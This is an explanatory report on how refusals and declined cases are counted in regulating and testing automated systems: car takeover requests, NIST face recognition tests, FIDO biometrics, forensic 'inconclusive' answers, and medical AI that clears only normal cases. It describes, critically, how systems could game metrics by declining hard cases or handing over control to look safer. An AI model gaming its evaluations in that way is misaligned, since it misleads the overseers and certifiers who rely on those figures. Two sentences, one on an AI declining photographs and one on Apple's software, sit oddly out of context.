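When an automated car cannot handle a situation, it can prompt a person to drive or it can stop. The prompt matters because the person may not be watching the road. Under the UN's driver-assistance rules, published on EUR-Lex, a driver using an assistance system always remains responsible for control. Only automated driving systems may let the driver disengage from driving.

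UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake on motorways while the driver does something else. If the system can predict when its operation will end, for example at a motorway exit, it must issue a takeover request (a "transition demand") early enough for the car to stop in time if the driver does not respond. If something unexpected happens, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

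The car has to keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over. If the driver does not, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally at least 10 seconds after the takeover request began. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may begin this manoeuvre at once.

At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now permits, a car covers about 360 metres in those 10 seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared takes another 9 seconds and 160 metres. The system must therefore remain in control for about half a kilometre after it signals the driver to take over. An AI system that declines to read a photograph does not have to keep working on the case, because someone can read the photograph later.

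The regulation sets numerical requirements for each handover but does not appear to limit the number of handovers. For example, one hypothetical car might ask the driver to take over every 10,000 kilometres and another every 100 kilometres. If drivers failed to respond to one request in 1,000, the first car would have to stop itself every 10 million kilometres on average and the second every 100,000. Both cars could comply with every timing rule despite this hundredfold difference.

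Frequent handovers can also make a system look safer than it is. If a car hands over whenever traffic becomes difficult, it will have fewer crashes per kilometre in automated mode. Regulation No. 157 requires cars to record each takeover request and each minimum-risk manoeuvre, so an authority with access to the records could calculate how often they occur.

### The 2026 rules on automated driving

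The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, adopted broader rules on 24 June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The rules consist of two texts with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

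AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by a vehicle security company, explains that the rules distinguish between driving features that need a "fallback user", who can take over when asked, and those that don't. If a feature needs a fallback user, the system must check that this person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe, controlled state called a "mitigated risk condition". A feature that works without a fallback user must reach that state without human help when it cannot continue.

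The draft required a system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The manufacturer has to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, contrasts this approach with a single "bright-line performance metric". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests.

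A manufacturer's safety case could include a limit on how often the system hands over control or stops, and an authority could ask for one. But no limit that applies to every manufacturer appears in the descriptions of the rules or the records of the negotiations.

The safety requirement also applies within the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather for which the manufacturer designed it. The manufacturer has to define these conditions in advance, whereas only Apple's software can determine whether a waveform is "classifiable". Even so, sudden fog may take a car outside these conditions mid-journey.

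Reporting duties focus on handovers and stops that go wrong. One reportable event is a system's "failure to achieve a mitigated risk condition when necessary". In April 2026 the engineering body SAE proposed rewording this item, noting that it did not require a report if the vehicle reached that condition but stopped in an unsafe place, or if conflicts occurred on the way (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). A stop in a live traffic lane might therefore not count as a failure under this item.

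The drafters have postponed some of these questions. In another April proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, experts recommended removing an explanation of how the two kinds of feature would handle such stops, because the working group had not fully explored the differences. Late changes to Regulation No. 185 also amended its fallback requirements (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The working group has since asked for authority to develop amendments to both texts, so a limit on handovers could still follow once authorities have data from the road.

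### Who sets a number for silence

| | Limit on wrong answers | Limit on silence | What people do when the system is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose sensors (FDA) | Numerical minimums for accuracy | No "clinically significant gaps" | Test blood from a finger, replace the sensor |
| Satellite approach, APV-I (ICAO) | One unwarned dangerous error in 5 million approaches | One interruption in 125,000 periods of 15 seconds; 99% to 99.999% availability | Break off the approach, use another aid |
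| Automated driving (UN) | As safe as a competent and careful driver | Timing of each handover under Regulation No. 157; no apparent limit on frequency | Take over, or let the car stop |

The difference exists partly because many airlines share the same satellites, so air traffic planners need to know how often the airlines could all lose guidance at once. ICAO's figures let planners decide whether an airport can do without its older equipment. A glucose monitor or a car belongs to one person, and its maker can choose what it connects to or where it operates, so a single figure for the whole category is harder to justify.

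The FDA could still require a glucose monitor to deliver a minimum share of readings over the sensor's full intended life and could limit the longest gap, with stricter figures for monitors that control insulin pumps. Dexcom and Senseonics already collect most of the data this would require. For cars, a limit on requests for the driver to take over would have to vary with the road and the weather, since a request may be appropriate in heavy snow but suggests a weak system on a clear, empty motorway.

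As in eye screening, limiting how often a system may decline to answer can encourage its maker to let it answer when it should not. A maker close to the limit could let a failing glucose sensor keep reporting, or let a car keep driving itself into fog. For satellite navigation, ICAO guards against this by pairing its limits on gaps with a much stricter limit on errors that come without a warning. The FDA's accuracy minimums could do the same for glucose sensors if makers include the extra readings in their accuracy results. The UN driving rules set no numerical limit on errors, so adding only a cap on handovers could make cars less safe.

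## Biometric and forensic tests: is a refusal a failure?

Aviation rules set separate limits on wrong positions and gaps in service. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software, combines errors and refusals in one figure. If a person is in the database and the software does not find them, NIST counts a miss, whether the software picked the wrong face, refused to process a blurred photograph or crashed. NIST publishes each algorithm's error rates under the developer's name, which lets buyers compare them. It does not approve or reject products.

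### A failed search counts as a miss

A face recognition algorithm converts a photograph into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face. It compares this template with those in a database and returns a list of candidates, each with a similarity score. A false negative, or miss, occurs when the person is in the database but the algorithm does not return the right identity with a high enough score. A false positive, or false alarm, occurs when the person is not in the database but the algorithm returns somebody.

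In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) tested 127 algorithms, mainly on police mugshots. They counted a search that failed for any reason as a miss, and calculated the miss rate as a share of all attempted searches for people in the database. They explain that algorithms "might elect to not produce a template" from a poor photograph, so a comparison between algorithms has to combine such failures with recognition errors. Otherwise a developer could improve an algorithm's score by having it refuse difficult photographs.

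NIST also counts it as a miss when an algorithm withholds the right answer because its confidence is too low. In a database of 12 million people, Microsoft's algorithm failed to rank the right person first in only 0.45% of searches. NIST then set a score threshold that would let only 1 in 1,000 searches for people outside the database raise a false alarm. With that threshold, the algorithm missed the right person in 15.8% of searches for people who were in the database. In nearly all of these misses, it had ranked the right person first but with a score below the threshold. If NIST had left out the withheld answers, the algorithm's measured accuracy would probably have been almost perfect.

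### People who are not in the database

Refusing a photograph lowers the false alarm rate. If an algorithm cannot process a photograph, NIST treats the result as an empty list of candidates, which is the right answer when the person is not in the database.

Let *F* be the share of photographs that the algorithm fails to process, *M* its miss rate on the rest and *A* its false alarm rate on the rest. Grother and colleagues combine them as follows:

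overall miss rate = *F* + (1 − *F*) × *M*

overall false alarm rate = (1 − *F*) × *A*

Suppose an algorithm refuses 5% of photographs. Among those it accepts, it misses 2% of the people who are in the database and raises false alarms for 1% of those who are not.

| Treatment of refused photographs | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2% | 1% |
| NIST's rule | 6.9% | 0.95% |
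| Treated as alarms | 1.9% | 5.95% |

NIST's rule treats a refusal as a non-match, which is the same as counting every declined case as negative in a diagnostic study. As with such a study, a buyer has to look at both error rates, in this case the false match rate and the false non-match rate.

Grother and colleagues consider this the right treatment for access control, where people want to be recognised and a refusal locks them out. They consider it wrong for detecting visa fraud, because an applicant who has already applied under another name does not want to be recognised and may submit a bad photograph on purpose. If the software returns nothing and the office treats this as "no match", the fraud succeeds. They write that the office should instead investigate a refused photograph as if the software had raised a false alarm. The last row of the table shows the effect, assuming that an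 investigation would identify everyone whose photograph the algorithm refused. Fewer people escape detection, but staff have about six times as many innocent applicants to check.

Under NIST's rule, an algorithm may still benefit slightly from refusing. NIST often compares miss rates at a fixed false alarm rate, so an algorithm that raises fewer false alarms can use a lower threshold and find more people. Refusing poor photographs would therefore help if they caused many false alarms and few correct matches. But the algorithm could get the same benefit without refusing, by giving every candidate a low score when the photograph is poor.

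In some other tests, everyone searched for is in the database. Grother and colleagues call this bad practice, partly because a developer who knows that a match always exists can game the test. An empty list is never the correct answer in such a test, so the developer could set the algorithm to always return candidates, even when the matches are weak.

### Refusals that were right

The main drawback of NIST's rule is that it counts even justified refusals as misses. Grother and colleagues looked at 600 searches in which one or both of the leading algorithms had failed to place the right person among the top 50 candidates. In about 30% of these searches, the pair of photographs to be matched included a tattoo of a face, which someone had filed as a portrait. In another 15%, the two photographs clearly showed different people because of a labelling mistake. No algorithm could have matched these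 pairs correctly, but one that rightly refused to process a tattoo would still have received a miss.

These impossible cases made up about 0.18% of all searches for people in the database. The best algorithms had so few misses that even this small share mattered. Subtracting it lowers Microsoft's miss rate from 0.45% to 0.27%. NIST gives corrected figures in its summary but does not adjust its main results.

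The rule also gives no credit for warning staff about a poor photograph. If a traveller looks away from the camera and the system refuses the photograph, staff can take another one immediately. If the system accepts it and finds no match, staff cannot tell from the low score whether the face is different or the picture is poor. Grother and colleagues themselves recommend detecting such problems when the photograph is taken and repeating it. But NIST's test, which uses stored photographs and allows no second attempt, counts either outcome as one miss.

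Tests on stored photographs also don't measure how often a live camera fails to get a usable picture. Biometric Update's *NIST and DHS Biometric Technology Center expecting significant accuracy gains* reports on trials in which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested recognition systems on volunteers. In the first trial, some systems failed to capture enough data up to 20% of the time.

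NIST (2021) kept the rule and the reason for it in a later edition of the face recognition report. The tests continue, now as the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). More than 350 algorithms have entered the part that compares one photograph with another, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

NIST treats refusals differently in different tests. For software that estimates a person's age from a photograph, it reports "failure to process" as a separate rate. This makes sense when accuracy is measured as the average error in years, because a photograph with no estimate has no obvious error to include.

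NIST's *Friction Ridge Image and Features (FRIF) Technology Evaluation (TE)* (2026) tested fingerprint search software from the Japanese company NEC. NIST leaves failed searches out of the average search time, the opposite of the rule for misses, because software that gives up immediately would otherwise look faster. This made no difference to NEC's average, because none of the timed searches failed. The software also processed every set of fingerprints, including more than 4 million in the databases.

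### FIDO certification: failed captures count, failed attempts may not

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for passwordless login, certifies components such as the fingerprint sensor or face recognition system in a phone. Accredited laboratories test each component on live volunteers, so they can observe failures to capture a face or finger as well as failures to recognise it.

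FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets limits on two kinds of error. A false reject occurs when the system turns away the rightful user, and a false accept occurs when it lets in somebody else who is simply presenting their own face or finger. The false reject rate is

The false rejection rate is the share of transactions by the rightful user that end in rejection or in which every attempt fails to capture a usable sample.

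Suppose a sensor reads the owner's finger but wrongly rejects it in 2% of transactions, and fails to get a usable reading in another 4%. Its false reject rate is 6%, counting both. Leaving out the transactions without a usable reading would lower the rate to 2.1%, low enough to make the sensor appear to qualify for any of FIDO's levels.

| Level | Minimum test subjects | False rejects | False accepts | Accepted spoofs |
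|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 7% | 1% | 15% |
| 1+ | 245 | 5% | 0.01% | 15% |
| 2 | 25 | 7% | 1% | 7% |
| 2+ | 245 | 5% | 0.01% | 7% |

The upper end of the margin of error has to be below the limit for both false rejects and false accepts. One passage of the requirements assigns the false accept limits to different levels than the table does, but the table fits the number of test subjects better. Comparing 25 people with one another produces only 300 pairs, too few to demonstrate a rate of 0.01%.

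A failed capture does not count as a false accept, because an impostor whose finger the sensor cannot read does not get in. This resembles NIST's rule in that giving no answer is an error only when the system should have recognised the person.

However, the maker defines what a transaction is. It sets the maximum number of attempts and the time limit, although the FIDO Alliance recommends no more than 30 seconds. A phone may prompt the user to dry a wet finger or move to better light and try again, and only the final outcome counts toward the false reject rate. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of failing, allowing three attempts instead of one would cut the false reject rate from 30% to 2.7%. The phone could then pass at every level, although its sensor was no better. In practice the gain would be smaller, since a finger too dry for one attempt is often too dry for the next.

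This is a reasonable way to measure whether people can unlock their phones, but it does not show how often they have to try. The laboratory must record every failed capture, yet FIDO sets no limit on failed attempts within a successful transaction. Retries that allow more comparisons can raise the measured false accept rate, because the laboratory applies the same maximum number of attempts when it measures false accepts. But an attempt that captures nothing gives an impostor no extra chance, so this does not discourage a maker from letting its sensor decline often.

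The false reject rate also excludes people who cannot register. If the system cannot create a template for someone after three tries, the laboratory records the failure and recruits a replacement. Suppose 5% of people cannot register and the system falsely rejects 3% of transactions by everyone else. The published rate would be 3%, but the system would fail about 8% of the time for the whole group.

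ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard on which FIDO draws, includes a "generalized false reject rate" that combines false rejects with failures to register and failures to capture. It also has a separate rate for each of those two failures. FIDO could set a limit on the generalized rate without inventing a new measure.

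The test conditions may also make refusals look rarer than they are. FIDO requires volunteers who are familiar with the system and motivated to succeed. Its requirements also say that laboratories will not necessarily test environments that make false rejects more common, because a false reject is only an inconvenience. That is fair for a phone that also accepts a PIN. But the same document covers systems that compare a selfie with a passport or driving licence, and the reasoning would be harder to defend if a refusal meant that someone could not open a bank account.

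An optional FIDO test could reveal whether refusals affect some groups more than others. It requires a false reject rate below 6% in each of several groups defined by age, gender and skin tone. Because complete capture failures count as false rejects, a camera that often failed to find faces with darker skin could not pass by declining to process them.

### Spoof detection: separate rates for no response

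Biometric systems also have to detect spoofs, such as a silicone fingerprint or a photograph held up to the camera. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) keeps silence out of the error rates for spoof detectors. It defines four measures:

| What a person presents | Wrong classification | No response |
|---|---|---|
| A spoof | Share classified as genuine | Share that cause no response |
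| A genuine face or finger | Share classified as spoofs | Share that cause no response |

A biometric sensor may not respond to a fake finger that is too unlike a real one, in which case the attack has failed. But if the sensor does not respond to a real finger, the rightful user is locked out. Counting all non-responses together would therefore mix successes with failures.

Separate rates help only if a certifier looks at all of them. For example, a detector might classify 1% of genuine fingers as spoofs and not respond to another 15%. It would inconvenience 16 in 100 genuine users, but a certifier that limited only wrong classifications would count just 1 of them.

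The 2023 edition of the standard introduced a measure for complete recognition systems that makes a high false reject rate harder to hide. It adds the share of spoofs that a system accepts to its false reject rate. A system that rejected everyone would accept 0% of spoofs but have a false reject rate of 100%, for a total of 100%. Rejecting one more spoof in every hundred therefore doesn't improve the total if the system also rejects one more rightful user in every hundred. The sum gives both errors equal weight, which may not suit a bank that worries more about fraud than about inconveniencing customers.

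NIST (2023) gave developers less room to decline when it tested 82 algorithms for detecting face spoofs. Each algorithm had to decide whether an image contained a spoof and give a confidence score from −1 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly), with 0 meaning "indeterminate". An algorithm could report doubt, but NIST calculated error rates by applying a threshold to the scores, so a 0 still counted as either a spoof or not a spoof.

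### When human examiners answer "inconclusive"

People who check face recognition results can decide that two photographs show the same person, that they show different people, or that one is too poor for a decision. In forensics, a firearms examiner compares microscopic marks on cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them, and a fingerprint examiner compares a print from a crime scene with a known person's. Both can similarly answer "inconclusive", and researchers have argued for years about how to count that answer.

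Two large studies show how much depends on whether a refusal counts as a failure. In *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons*, Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues (2014) sent test sets to 218 firearms examiners. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) tested 169 fingerprint examiners. The fingerprint figures below cover the 10,052 comparisons in which the examiner considered the crime scene print good enough to identify someone.

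| Examiner's answer | Cartridges, same gun | Cartridges, different guns | Prints, same finger | Prints, different fingers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 1,075 | 22 | 3,663 | 6 |
| Inconclusive | 11 | 735 | 1,856 | 455 |
| Different source | 4 | 1,421 | 450 | 3,622 |
| Total | 1,090 | 2,178 | 5,969 | 4,083 |

In the next table, the false positive rate is the error rate for items from different sources, and the false negative rate is the error rate for items from the same source.

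| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Cartridges: false positives | Cartridges: false negatives | Prints: false positives | Prints: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.15% | 7.5% |
| Left out | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.17% | 10.9% |
| Counted as errors | 34.8% | 1.4% | 11.3% | 38.6% |

A lawyer could therefore tell a jury that firearms examiners are wrong 1% or 35% of the time when comparing samples from different guns, citing the same study for either figure. The fingerprint examiners had also declined many cases at an earlier stage. They judged that 23% of the 17,121 prints they saw had no value for comparison, and that another 18% were good enough only for ruling someone out.

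### Correct, wrong or neither

Those who count inconclusive answers as correct argue that these answers don't implicate anyone. Some cartridge cases carry too few marks for a decision, and an examiner who says so has done the job properly. Counting inconclusive answers as errors would also encourage examiners to guess, which may help convict an innocent person, whereas a phone that wrongly rejects its owner only delays them by a few seconds.

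Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of Scientific Measurements in Forensic Science*, object that an inconclusive answer can be a mistake. If the marks are clear enough for a decision, an examiner who does not reach one has failed to use the evidence. An inconclusive answer could also deprive an innocent suspect of a result that would have cleared them. If "inconclusive" never counts against examiners, those who know they are in a study can give that answer for every difficult item and achieve an error rate near zero. NIST's rule is meant to prevent this behaviour in software. The published totals cannot show whether examiners behaved this way.

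The answers in the firearms study give the objection some support. Examiners answered "inconclusive" for 34% of the pairs from different guns but only 1% of those from the same gun. If "inconclusive" meant only that the marks were poor, the two shares should have been closer. In *Treatment of Inconclusives in the AFTE Range of Conclusions*, Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2020) found similar imbalances in other firearms studies.

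Laboratory policy probably explains part of the difference. All the guns in the study were the same model, and some laboratories do not allow examiners to rule out a gun of the right model from fine marks alone. Even so, an inconclusive answer in this study was strong evidence that the guns were different, and a jury that took it as neutral would be misled. The imbalance was reversed in the fingerprint study, where examiners gave inconclusive answers for 31% of pairs from the same finger and 11% of pairs from different fingers.

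Some evaluators count inconclusive answers as neither correct nor wrong. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) left them out when it calculated error rates. It put the false positive rate in a firearms study at 1 in 66 and added that the true rate could be as high as 1 in 46. Leaving out inconclusive answers suits a trial in which an examiner testifies to a match, because the jury needs to know how often definite answers are wrong. The resulting rate does not show how often examiners reach a definite answer, so it is an incomplete measure of the forensic method.

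In *Inconclusive Decisions and Error Rates in Forensic Science*, Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), a group that includes NIST scientists, suggest describing an inconclusive answer as appropriate or inappropriate, depending on whether the examiner followed the method, rather than as correct or incorrect. Measuring how well the method separates matching from non-matching items is a separate task that requires the full table of answers. An examiner can follow the rules perfectly and still produce little useful information if the rules call for "inconclusive" too often.

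### How courts have responded

Courts have not settled on a way to count inconclusive answers, but some have limited what examiners may say. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), the Supreme Court of Maryland discussed at length how inconclusive answers affect the error rates in firearms studies. It ruled 4–3 that the trial court should not have let an examiner testify without qualification that bullets from a crime scene came from the defendant's gun, because the studies did not show that examiners could reliably make such a definite claim in real cases. Other US courts have continued to admit firearms testimony, often with limits on how certain the examiner may sound.

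The Maryland ruling restricted the strength of the claim but did not require courts to treat inconclusive answers as errors. If an AI system's accuracy figures depended heavily on the cases it declined, a certifier could similarly approve it only for a weaker use, such as suggesting matches for a person to check.

### Telling justified refusals from convenient ones

As in diagnostic studies, counting every refusal as a failure prevents gaming but gives no credit for justified caution. Which problem is worse depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. NIST's rule suits a system that unlocks a door for staff, but a rule that pushed forensic examiners to guess would be dangerous.

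Dror and Scurich propose reducing both problems by having independent experts judge whether each test item contains enough information for an answer. Researchers would then count "inconclusive" as correct if the item contains too little information and as an error if it contains enough. The experts would have to judge the items before seeing anyone's results, or they might decide that an item contains too little information just because participants found it hard.

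NIST partly did this after the test, when it reviewed the 600 failed searches. It identified the tattoos and mislabelled pairs, but still counted failures on photographs that were merely difficult. About 35% of the pairs included a face in profile or turned on its side, and Grother and colleagues kept these as fair misses because some algorithms had matched such photographs.

Expert judgement has its own limits. Grother and colleagues also examined 330 apparent false alarms from each of two algorithms. They concluded that about 46% involved one person filed under two identities. For another third, they could not tell whether the photographs showed one person, twins or two people who looked alike.

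## Systems cleared to answer only the cases they are sure of

Police forces and courts want face recognition software and forensic examiners to answer whenever the evidence allows it. Some medical AI systems are meant to settle only the cases they classify with the most confidence, usually by reporting them as normal. They pass the rest to the doctors or laboratory staff who would otherwise have examined every case. If such a system settles a tenth of the cases, staff have a tenth fewer to examine, and the other patients get the same care as before.

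A company that sells its system as a way to save labour wants it to answer more cases, whereas makers usually have an incentive to have their systems decline more. The system may then clear people who are ill. A certifier therefore needs to know how often the system is wrong in the cases it settles alone, what share it settles, and how well humans handle the rest, which may be harder on average than their old workload.

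### Cervical smears: a maximum instead of a minimum

In the 1990s the FDA approved a system of this kind, NeoPath's AutoPap, which examined Pap smears, the slides of cervical cells that laboratories check for cancer and its early signs. The FDA's database lists the machine as *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, first approved for quality control in September 1995. NeoPath also wanted AutoPap to clear some slides before anyone had looked at them, and Clinica's *Machine vision proposed for primary Pap screening* reports that NeoPath had to ask twice for permission. In January 1998 a panel of FDA advisers voted 8–0 for approval with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NEOPATH AUTOPAP AUTOMATED PAP SMEAR ANALYZER RECOMMENDED FOR PRIMARY SCREENING*. The FDA approved the new use that May.

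According to the 1998 entry under *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, AutoPap identifies up to 25% of the slides it successfully processes as needing no further review, and at least 15% for a second manual review. If a laboratory runs 1,000 slides and the machine fails to process 40, at most 240 of the other 960 can skip human review. People examine at least 720 slides, and at least 144 of those twice, for a total of at least 864 examinations. That is at most 10% fewer than if someone had looked at each of the 960 slides once. Much of the benefit presumably came from moving people's attention away from the slides that looked safest.

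The 25% figure is a maximum for coverage, unlike the minimums discussed for glucose sensors and eye screening. It also limits the harm from a bad algorithm. If AutoPap had chosen slides at random, people would still have examined about three-quarters of the abnormal ones.

Laboratories could not use AutoPap on slides they had designated "high risk", and only trained staff under a qualified supervisor could operate it. The FDA kept the same two percentages when it later allowed AutoPap to be used on slides prepared by a newer method, according to a copy of the record on PubAnnotation.

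The evidence for approval came from a prospective study of more than 25,000 slides at five laboratories. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports that AutoPap was more accurate overall than current practice, with fewer false negatives and fewer false positives. The study tested the machine in its intended use, so it seems to have compared laboratory practice with and without AutoPap. If so, the result includes the work of the people who examined the slides AutoPap passed on to them. Many later studies of AI leave out this human work.

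Genius Digital Diagnostics, a more recent cervical screening system, operates less independently. It uses AI to help find abnormal cells, but according to the FDA material, qualified staff are to interpret the images themselves and examine the glass slide under a microscope if they are uncertain.

### Chest X-rays: a system with one possible answer

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist. It received EU certification in 2022, and Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* describes it as the first medical imaging AI that a regulator had approved to make diagnoses autonomously. IDx-DR has a strong claim to have been first, since the FDA authorised it four years earlier. But IDx-DR tries to answer for every patient, whereas ChestLink answers only "normal" and leaves every other image to a radiologist. Oxipit's *What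 is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* gives differences of opinion between radiologists as one reason for this restriction.

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested the system on X-rays of 1,529 adults from four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. The images were taken consecutively in January 2020, so the researchers did not pick easy cases. Three chest radiologists provided the reference standard and sorted the abnormal images by seriousness, from critical to unremarkable.

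| Reference standard | Reported as normal by ChestLink | Passed to a radiologist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 10 | 1,090 | 1,100 |
| Normal | 120 | 309 | 429 |
| Total | 130 | 1,399 | 1,529 |

The usual ways of counting declined cases give strange results for a system like this:

| Treatment of the 1,399 images passed on | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0% (0 of 10) | 100% (120 of 120) |
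| Counted as errors | 0% (0 of 1,100) | 28.0% (120 of 429) |
| Counted as positive | 99.1% (1,090 of 1,100) | 28.0% (120 of 429) |
| Counted as negative | 0% (0 of 1,100) | 100% (429 of 429) |

ChestLink never calls an image abnormal, so its sensitivity is zero unless declined cases count as positive. Plesner and colleagues counted them that way, which matches hospital practice, where a radiologist reads every image the system declines. Specificity then measures the system's benefit, because it is the share of normal images the system could report correctly. For ChestLink this was 28%, which amounted to 7.8% of all images.

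The sensitivity of 99.1% is the share of abnormal images that the system kept for a radiologist. A patient whose X-ray ChestLink has reported as normal would want to know how often such reports are wrong. Of the 130 images it would have reported alone, 10 were abnormal, or about 1 in 13. Only one of these was critical, a faint sign of pneumonia according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*.

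The error rate looks high partly because 72% of the images in these hospitals were abnormal. A Finnish study of 10,000 X-rays from primary care, which Oxipit (2022) described in a press release, found a sensitivity of 99.8%, a specificity of 36.4% and no missed critical findings. A later multicentre study, *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, puts the share of normal images in the Finnish study at 46–48%. By those figures, ChestLink would have reported about 1,700 images alone, or 17% of the total, which is twice the share in Denmark. Roughly 11 of those 1,700, or 1 in 150, would have been abnormal. A certifier could reasonably allow such a system in family doctors' clinics but not in hospitals with very sick patients.

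In their original reports, the Danish radiologists detected 72.3% of the abnormal images and correctly called 91.8% of the normal images normal. Almost two-thirds of their misses were minor findings that these hospitals do not routinely report. Their lower detection rate does not make ChestLink the better reader. Diagnostic Imaging quotes the researchers as calling the comparison "not meaningful" because ChestLink's developers had set it only to avoid misses.

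The human figures also leave out something similar to declined cases, because the researchers excluded 22 of the radiologists' reports as insufficient. The totals show that all 22 were for abnormal images and 20 were for critical ones. Counting them as misses lowers the radiologists' sensitivity from 72.3% to 70.8%, and their sensitivity for critical findings from 93.5% to 90.4%.

### Later evidence and the legal position

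How much work a system can take over depends heavily on what counts as normal. In a 2024 study, Plesner and colleagues tried an AI tool on "unremarkable" X-rays and compared three thresholds, as AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?* reports:

| Remarkable images missed | Unremarkable images correctly identified |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24.5% |
| 1% | 47.1% |
| 2% | 52.7% |

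Raising the accepted miss rate from 0.1% to 1% nearly doubles the number of unremarkable images the tool can identify, but raising it further to 2% adds little. Plesner told the Radiological Society of North America that the method could have reported more than 20% of all chest X-rays in the study. The multicentre study found that another AI system could identify half of the normal images and reduce radiologists' reporting work by 15%.

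The severity of misses matters as well as their number. In the 2024 study, radiologists missed more remarkable images than the AI did at these thresholds, but the AI's mistakes were potentially more serious on average. Plesner thinks this is because radiologists take the patient's circumstances into account. An accurate "normal" report does not always settle what care a patient needs. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal.

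Before ChestLink reports alone at a hospital, Oxipit runs it on the hospital's past images to find what share it can safely automate. Radiologists and Oxipit's medical staff then check its reports for a time, according to HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement*. Because the share differs so much between hospitals and clinics, testing at each site is more useful than a single coverage figure from a trial. The Swedish company Sectra has since bought Oxipit, and AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* confirms that ChestLink still has its certification.

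British hospitals cannot use ChestLink this way. Nash and colleagues explain that autonomous reporting is illegal in the UK because its radiation rules require a human to sign the report. No comparable product appears to have clearance in the United States. The FDA has given tools that draft reports "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) describes one that would cover more than 100 findings, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announces the same status for another. A radiologist still finalizes the reports these tools draft, so neither decision shows how the FDA would assess a system that reports normal images without a radiologist.

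### Skin lesions: who decides that the system should not answer

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, can discharge patients from the UK's urgent skin cancer pathway without a dermatologist. Staff photograph a suspicious mole or other lesion through a magnifying lens on a smartphone. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the pathway with advice on what to watch for. If DERM labels it as cancer or a possible precursor, a dermatologist reviews the photographs. DERM has a CE mark in Class III, the EU's highest risk class; ChestLink's is in Class IIb, one level below. In June 2026 the company announced a Class III mark for a version that works on an ordinary smartphone, according to BriefGlance's *Smartphone AI Earns Top Medical Mark to Fight Skin Cancer* (2026).

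When a lesion has features of more than one type, DERM reports the most serious type rather than "inconclusive", so uncertain cases usually go to a dermatologist. But DERM cannot assess every lesion. About 25% of urgent referrals are not eligible, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), an assessment by NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on new treatments and devices. Ineligible lesions include those under hair, on the palms or soles, under the nails, and on moist surfaces such as the lips.

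If staff exclude these lesions beforehand, they are not strictly declined cases, but they reduce the benefit just as much. Suppose GPs refer 1,000 lesions urgently and 250 are not eligible. About 6% of urgent referrals are cancer, so the other 750 might include 45 cancers. DERM's sensitivity was 97% in the company's NHS data, so it would miss one or two of them. Its specificity was 45% in one study and 73% in another, so it would discharge between about 320 and 515 people. The possible saving in dermatologists' time is large but very uncertain.

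The number of missed cancers is uncertain too. The NHS data cover 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 were assessed by a recent version of DERM and had a final outcome that the company could use to calculate sensitivity. Missed cases are generally hard to count when a system settles cases alone. Patients whom DERM discharges are less likely to have a biopsy, so a missed cancer may not be found for months, if at all.

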